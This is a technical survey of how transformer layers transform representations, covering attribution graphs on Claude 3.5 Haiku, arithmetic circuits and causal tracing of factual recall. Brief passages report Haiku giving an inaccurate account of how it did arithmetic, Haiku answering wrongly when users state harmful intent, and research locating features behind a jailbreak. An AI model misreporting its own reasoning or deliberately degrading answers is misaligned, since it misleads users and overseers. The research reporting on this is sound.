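Erasing and strengthening appear in a different order across depth when measured from activations rather than weights. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and measured the cosine similarity between each block's output and the residual stream at its input. The similarity was briefly positive near the start, then mostly negative through the rest of the first half of the model, which suggests erasing. It turned positive around the middle, which suggests strengthening. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this change of sign to define a model's effective depth.

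Both results can be right because they measure different things. Each neuron counts equally in the classes, including enrichment neurons that are rarely active. The cosine with the stream depends mostly on the stream's largest components, so it can be negative when a few active neurons write against one large component, even if many others strengthen small components. Csordás and colleagues also note that the cosine doesn't reveal new features that a block writes while it erases or strengthens old ones.

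Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured erasure more directly in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by comparing the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these outputs had an average cosine of about −0.2, and of −0.4 in extreme cases. If both outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern didn't appear between layers further apart, or at all in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

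Feed-forward blocks seem to make most of these corrections. Their outputs tended to oppose those of the previous feed-forward block and of the attention block just before them. The outputs of attention blocks tended to agree with one another. When Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's output before the next layer received it, the opposition grew roughly in proportion to the scaling, so it is unlikely that both layers were just responding to something earlier.

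They then approximated the next layer of Llama 3.1 8B by a linear map and estimated λ, as defined above, for the 50 most prominent directions in the earlier layer's output. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer erased some directions and strengthened others by about half. These 50 directions hold only about 15% of the output's variance, and what happens to the rest is unknown.

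Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They didn't test this explanation, but corrections were more frequent on tokens that depend heavily on context. A line break averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

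Feed-forward blocks sometimes promote the right answer more than they suppress the wrong one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found this in the relevant layers by measuring changes in the two answers' probabilities with activation patching on 160 pairs of prompts. The result contradicted the paper's initial conjecture that attention promotes the right answer and feed-forward blocks suppress the wrong one.

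### How normalisation shrinks old components

A component can lose influence even if no neuron writes in the opposite direction. Suppose the stream has length 10 and its component along u is 2, which is 0.2 of the stream's length. A block then adds a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to both the stream and u. The component is still 2, but the stream's length has grown to √200, or about 14.1, so the component's share of the length falls to 0.14. Because later blocks read the normalised stream, u contributes about 30% less to the input of each of their neurons. After n additions of length 10, each perpendicular to u and to everything before it, the share is 1/√(n + 1) of its original size, so three additions halve it.

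All old components shrink by the same factor, so their proportions don't change, and larger input weights in a later neuron can compensate. The neuron's bias doesn't shrink, however, so a neuron that activates only when the share of u exceeds 0.17 would be active before the addition and inactive after it. Conversely, erasing one large component shortens the stream and enlarges everything else in the normalised copy.

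In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream grows faster than the outputs that blocks add to it. The size of these outputs relative to the stream is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers.

Even so, normalisation may leave too much of the old content in place. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) argues that traces of the input token persist and interfere as the residual stream shifts towards representing the next token. Adding a learned gate that scales down the old stream maintained or improved accuracy on the paper's benchmarks.

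### Which input tokens a representation depends on

A feed-forward block can change the mix of information that attention has brought to "bank" by strengthening some tokens' contributions more than others, though it can't bring in anything from other positions itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured how much this happens in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*.

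Their norm-based method writes a representation as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, plus a constant. The length, or norm, of each vector measures how much its token contributes. If the attention weights are held fixed, one can carry this split exactly through attention, the residual connection and normalisation. One can't do the same with the nonlinearity σ, because applying σ to a sum isn't the same as applying it to each term and adding the results.

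Kobayashi and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual input. For a neuron with pre-activation z = Σ z_j, where z_j comes from token j, the contribution of token j to the activation works out as

z_j σ(z) / z

Each token's share of a neuron's activation is proportional to its contribution to the pre-activation. If "river" supplies 3 and "bank" supplies 1, three quarters of what a ReLU neuron adds counts as coming from "river". Adding up a token's shares of what all the neurons add gives its new vector, and a token gains weight if the neurons it activates have a strong effect.

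They applied the method to 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides, and to the smallest GPT-2 and OPT models. They measured change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the contributions before and after a component. The feed-forward computation produced an average change of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The changes were largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT, and in the early layers of GPT-2.

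The contributions that grew the most were often between parts of a word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera" in BERT or "rather" and "than" in GPT-2. In BERT's layer 11, many were between two occurrences of the same word. The growth correlated only weakly with how often two tokens occur together (0.06 to 0.14 in BERT). The linguistic categories are less certain, because one researcher assigned them, and only to the 50 pairs with the most growth in each layer.

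Much of the change a feed-forward block makes disappears before the next attention block. The residual connection adds back the original vector, which in most layers is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, so the sum mostly keeps the old mix. Normalisation then shrinks the few coordinates where feed-forward outputs are unusually large. When researchers left out the 1% of coordinates that normalisation scales down most, BERT's feed-forward score dropped from 0.21 to 0.09, and GPT-2's from 0.15 to 0.02.

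Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. Their measure may instead give too much weight to those few coordinates. A change in the other 99% may add little length but still affect neurons that receive it. In GPT-2, normalisation affects only the copy passed to the next block, so whatever it shrinks remains in the stream for later layers.

### Large outputs and small net changes

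Neurons' outputs can also cancel inside a single block. If one neuron adds 5v and another adds −4.5v, both are strongly active, but together they add only 0.5v. *RACE* (2026) therefore scores a neuron by how far its output points along the block's total output, which separates neurons that support the update from those that oppose it.

Treating the block as one unit hides this opposition. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) measured cancellation in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a score that becomes more negative the more the model's parts oppose each other. Separating 1,120 of the last layer's 8,960 neurons from the rest lowered the score from −0.03 to −0.11 for the same model and inputs. The largest part of the difference came from opposition between these neurons and others in the same layer.

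Attention and feed-forward blocks can also offset each other. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which representations vary, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the bottleneck layer, attention raised effective rank by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward block lowered it by 6.6%, so the layer as a whole changed it much less than either block did.

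The length of an output is therefore a poor guide to its net effect. A large output may mostly cancel, while a short one can erase an important component. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) measures the change in each feature instead. It passes the stream through a sparse autoencoder E with and without the block's output m and takes the difference:

Δz = E(x_out) − E(x_out − m)

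A positive entry means the block strengthened or introduced a feature, and a negative entry means it weakened or erased one. The result holds only for the stream immediately after the block. In models where adjacent layers oppose each other, checking whether the change lasts requires repeating the comparison at least one layer later.

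## How attended facts are combined: circuits for two-step recall and addition

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this sentence and how it adds 36 and 59. In both cases, later feed-forward blocks use what earlier ones produced, and attention moves information between tokens.

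### Building an attribution graph

The researchers used attribution graphs, a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. An ordinary transcoder imitates one feed-forward block. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated outputs of that layer and all later ones:

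z^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) z^ℓ', summed over all layers ℓ' ≤ ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, z^ℓ lists the feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the output of the layer's feed-forward block. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

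When the imitations simply replace the blocks, their errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this replacement in an 18-layer model, using prompts where the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each block's real output and its imitation, as an "error node". They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at the values they had on that prompt. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt. Its features now affect one another linearly, so the pre-activation of a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s:

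h_t = Σ z_s w_(s→t)

The nodes are active features, token vectors and error nodes, with z_s set to 1 for the last two. The weight w_(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. Each term in the sum is an edge in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes" and label them.

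Such a graph separates feed-forward computation from attention. Each active feature stands for feed-forward computation, and each edge between two token positions goes through attention.

### From Dallas to Austin

At "Dallas", features for the city activate features for Texas. The prompt never mentions Texas, so the model has to supply it from its weights. In the graph, the step from Dallas to Texas is feed-forward.

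Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". Because the model predicts the next word at "is", attention must bring information from both "capital" and "Dallas" to that position. The Texas and "say a capital" features both contribute to a group labelled "say Austin", which raises the probability of "Austin". This last feed-forward step combines two inputs in the same way as the neuron for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to Austin that skips the intermediate step, so the model uses both routes at once.

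The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations.

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". Haiku now named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas.
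- Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku continue with words that aren't capitals.

The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence for the graph than the changes in its features. The procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento", so later layers must use the state identified in the intermediate step. The experiment does not measure how much this route and the memorised shortcut each contribute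 to the normal answer.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the intermediate step in 100 questions of this kind. They had a language model group the features in each graph, and it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs. This suggests that the Texas step is typical, though finding such a group doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

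#### Where the simple picture needs correcting

A cross-layer graph can make a gradual process look like a single step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaces this chain with features in layer 1. The ordinary graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph hides. The step from Dallas to Texas may also involve several feed-forward blocks.

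Attention heads can also do some of the conversion themselves. Ameisen and colleagues found this when studying how the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour sports in general, and another leads from Michael Jordan to features about basketball. Some Michael Jordan features also raise the probability of "basketball" through attention alone, without any later feed-forward feature.

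### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is easier to study because researchers can test a feature on every problem of a given type. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature at the equals sign. For 36 + 59, they found an approximate path, a last-digit path, and a path of intermediate precision that is not in the table.

| Stage | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
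|---|---|---|
| At the two numbers | About 30; about 59 | Ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| At "=", one number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| At "=", both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| At "=", the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Between the first and second rows, attention carries information about the numbers to the equals sign. Feed-forward features perform the remaining computation. Together, the two paths make 95 the most likely answer because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

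#### Why the model needs lookup features

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the third row "lookup table" features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model can't go straight from the numbers to the sum. Attention brings in one contribution from each number, so a feature's pre-activation has the form f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c. It follows that

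f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right is positive, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore cannot be active only for sums of 5. This is the same limit on affine functions as in the conjunction proof, and it does not apply to gated neurons.

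Two feed-forward steps get around the limit. The first detects particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. The second collects pairs with the same result, so that "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections in the transcoder's weights, so they aren't specific to one prompt.

#### Testing the two paths

When the researchers inhibited the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, while the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting "ends in 9", however, gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict. Inhibiting the approximate features at the two numbers weakened the approximate path but not the last-digit path.

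The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps to predict the final 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

A lookup result can also serve as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed later features that multiply by 3. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model answer 27.

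Haiku described its method incorrectly. When asked how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same lookup and sum features as before.

### Arithmetic neurons in Llama

Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by studying neurons directly, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that arithmetic depends on a small share of feed-forward neurons, mostly in the middle and later layers, each of which applies a narrow rule. One neuron might respond when a number lies in a certain range, another when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, and another when both numbers are equal. No neuron computes the answer alone, and they called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

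Haiku's features include many of the same rules. Ameisen and colleagues also trace the connections between these features, describing a "graph of heuristics" in which lookup features turn rules about the inputs into rules about the sum. Both studies found many partial answers that combine near the end of the computation, and neither found the addition procedure taught in school.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons work when a problem is written in another form. The form strongly affected the accuracy of the models they studied. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplication problems written as Python code, 75% of those written in symbols and 65% of word problems.

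For each form, they used activation patching to rank the neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms. In one test, they replaced the activations of all other neurons in these layers with their averages. Performance on addition and subtraction stayed close to the full model's when the shared set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared set severely reduced performance, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect. They left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout, so the result covers only the last part of the computation.

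The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit for every form and fails when this circuit is in the wrong state.

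The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both runs have the same correct answer, and in the late layers these neurons may already carry it. Copying their activations could then insert the answer regardless of what went wrong earlier. This is plausible given the neurons' roles, and because rules about the result outnumber rules about the inputs by more than three to one. The experiment does show that the neurons write the answer in a way that works for symbols, words and code.

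The neurons' roles also vary more than the term "form-invariant" suggests. For addition problems, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three forms. The average over the four arithmetic operations was 31%, although many of the other shared neurons had some rule types in common across forms.

### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas and addition examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

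One reason is error nodes, which influence later features, but the graph doesn't show what causes them. In one example, a user disguises a request to write malware with odd spelling and capitals, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't be used to trace what triggered the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with a replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. In their two graphs of one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. Later improvements have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the total number of active features across all layers instead of fixing the number in each layer, which raised the score by 0.04.

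A graph with few errors can still describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder learns to match the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and may compute them differently. To check this, the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the real one. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of effects.

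Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a substitute should meet a stricter standard by predicting the same tokens as the original when it runs as a whole, without error nodes to correct it. Their corrected neurons preserved predictions better than transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures, but they had set weakly active neurons to zero without training a correction.

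Graphs also omit inactive features, even when it matters why they are inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote replies declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku gives a made-up answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but those features don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them.

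Features can also be mislabeled. Working from text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it was actually the lookup feature for 6 and 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every sum, which isn't possible for most subjects. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the work by grouping features by what influences them and what they influence, and having a language model write and test the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they used this method to find groups of features behind a jailbreak that produces harmful advice, and could then steer those groups.

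### Bringing attention into the graphs

Because the method holds attention weights fixed, a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular position. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the probability of the later one, but not why the model attended to it.

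Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. Before scaling and the softmax, a head's attention score from position i to position j is

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

If x_i and x_j are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A pair with activations z_a and z_b and directions v_a and v_b contributes z_a z_b (v_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_b). The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend from position i to position j. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to decide which heads to examine.

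In the Aunt Sally text, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the input that 3–10% of the model's heads use to compute attention scores. Haiku then produced common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

The extension makes the feed-forward steps harder to follow. The number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues placed sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to break the paths into short pieces. Without transcoders, an edge through a feed-forward block is only a local approximation, which may not hold for other prompts. The attention scores also don't fully explain the attention weights, because the softmax makes each weight depend on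 the scores at other positions.

#### Attention that compares

Some results suggest that attention does more than move information between tokens. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others attend when they don't. Their outputs activate features for plausible or discordant statements, which lead to "yes" or "no". Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to the heads' attention scores was enough to turn "yes" into "no". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this.

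The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 is 23. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that Haiku first computes the sum. A feature for numbers 5 apart interacts with the "5" in the question, and the heads respond to the match. Haiku therefore seems to check a sum differently from how it produces one, using attention for a comparison that one might have expected feed-forward blocks to make.

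In multiple-choice questions, "correct answer" features mark the right option, and heads that attend to them bring the option's letter to the end of the prompt. When the researchers weakened these features at the right option and added them at a wrong one, Haiku's choice changed. They could not work out how the model computes these features because error nodes hid that part of the graph.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the same approach to explain why Haiku gives wrong answers to users who state harmful intentions. On 129 two-option questions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1% when the user stated such an intention first. Features that detect harm interact with a refusal feature at the end of the prompt and reduce attention to the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers describe these results as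 preliminary.

Training can also make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the effect behind an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer position pairs than in the ordinary model.

### From complete accounts to safety work

Researchers disagree about whether this work will lead to a full account of a language model. Cammarata is more optimistic than most of the field. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay from the company Goodfire, argues that a network's own neurons can be understood without training substitutes for them, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. Changing the design of such models made 99–100% of last-layer neurons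 easy to interpret. Cammarata has also examined language models, but presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would work directly on problems that matter for safe AI development and judge its progress by experiments.

Some newer tools aim only to find the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that finds these steps more reliably. Such a tool might reveal "Texas" in the Dallas question, but not which feed-forward blocks produced it.

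On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had developed attribution graphs, announced a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, which the team judges has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspecting their activations has become more urgent, and investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was computing when it acted. Translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors with it, but is not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

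## At which layers and positions the transformations happen

Attribution graphs trace one answer through individual features. Research on factual recall works at a coarser level and examines which layers and token positions a model needs to produce a learned fact. Facts suit this research because each has a subject, a relation and usually one correct answer.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching and runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct answer is "Seattle".

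- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model miss the answer.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activity of one component c at one position.

The indirect effect of a component is the probability that restoring it recovers:

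IE(c) = P(answer | noise, c restored) − P(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

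The stream in layer 15 contains whatever earlier blocks have written, so the large effect of restoring it doesn't show which blocks produced the relevant information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the stream at one layer while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers had almost as much effect as before. Clean information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle feed-forward blocks to be useful. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values made no such difference.

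They concluded that these blocks recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Because the noise affects only the subject, the method reveals little about how the model processes the relation.

### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model. They divide recall into three steps.

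First, the model adds information about the subject at the subject's last token. The researchers applied the prediction matrix to the stream there, took the 50 highest-scoring words and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of such words rose with depth to nearly 50%. The researchers then removed either the feed-forward or the attention outputs at this position, ten consecutive layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, removing early feed-forward outputs cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

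Second, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Third, attention at that token uses it to extract the right answer from the subject's stream. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject reduced the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking its attention to the subject, in somewhat higher layers, reduced it by up to 60%.

Attention does more than copy a finished answer. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention block's output for 68.2% of facts, but in these cases it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's residual stream. The answer was the top-ranked word in feed-forward outputs at the last token for 31.3% of facts. In 30.2% of the attention cases, a head's matrix W_O W_V alone linked a subject token to the answer, so attention parameters may also store some facts.

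In recall, early feed-forward blocks prepare the information that later attention heads select. In the "Golden Gate Bridge" example, attention came first and supplied the inputs that a feed-forward neuron combined. The evidence for the first step in recall is less specific than the evidence for the other steps, because a word from a Wikipedia passage may be associated with the subject without being a fact about it.

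### Tests on newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token again had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models built on it, early attention blocks also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of the feed-forward blocks.

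A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored the stream, then severed one kind of block by resetting its output to the corrupted version in the layers where its effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
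| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the severed attention layers, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero instead. In most Qwen models, removing early attention this way clearly reduced how many of the model's top predictions were words related to the subject. They conclude that these models store many facts in early attention.

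The results don't require that conclusion. A name such as "Space Needle" consists of several tokens, and attention has to combine them at the last one before a feed-forward block can respond to the whole name. Removing attention at that point would damage recall even if attention stored no facts. The severing test may also underestimate attention's role. In that test, only one position has a clean stream and the name's other tokens still contain noise, so severing attention removes little clean information.

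*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traced the early effect on recall mainly to feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. This held in all four models tested, including LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen and in Dream, whose training started from Qwen's weights.

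#### Neurons for particular people and places

Some feed-forward neurons in early layers each seem to respond to a single subject. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in seven models, using 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. They ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently each one activated at the last token of a subject's name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of subjects. In the examples they tested, misspellings, abbreviations and translations of a name usually activated the same neuron.

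Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 lowered a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. The researchers describe these neurons as necessary for recall, but the experiment shows only that they can disrupt it. Multiplying by −3 subtracts three times a neuron's usual output rather than just removing that output, so it doesn't test whether recall fails without the neuron.

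The reverse experiment is more convincing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token an average vector for many subjects and activated a single neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model had ranked the correct answer in its top five predictions when given the real name. Activating the neuron for the right subject returned the answer to the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a neuron for another subject. The researchers chose the activation strength separately for each subject, which may inflate the result. Effects were also weaker in other model families.

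These neurons identify a subject rather than a single fact about it, so the finding is compatible with the evidence that individual facts don't each have their own few neurons.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues tested their account of recall by changing facts with ROME, the editing method whose failures on reworded questions Niu and colleagues documented. ROME treats W_out in one layer as a table that maps hidden activations to outputs. Let a be the vector of hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several random beginnings of the text. The researchers search for a block output m that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". They then replace W_out with

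W_out + (m − W_out a) (C⁻¹a)ᵀ / (aᵀ C⁻¹ a)

The matrix C records how strongly each pair of hidden units is active together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by a gives exactly m. Of all the matrices that do this, the new one changes the block's outputs on that text the least, measured by total squared difference.

In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which doesn't rely on any assumption about how the block stores facts, reached 99.6%. Success on the edited sentence is therefore weak evidence about where the model had stored the fact.

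Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally use, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13).

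Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, the task most similar to tracing.

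They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle feed-forward block could store any fact, which would explain why edits work in many layers. The result undermines the use of tracing to pick a layer, including Choe and colleagues' advice to edit attention in Qwen, which was based on tracing. Tracing has been more useful for choosing the token position, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

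#### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the residual stream at the subject's tokens after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same vectors there. The earliest layer at which they could do this without changing the answer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

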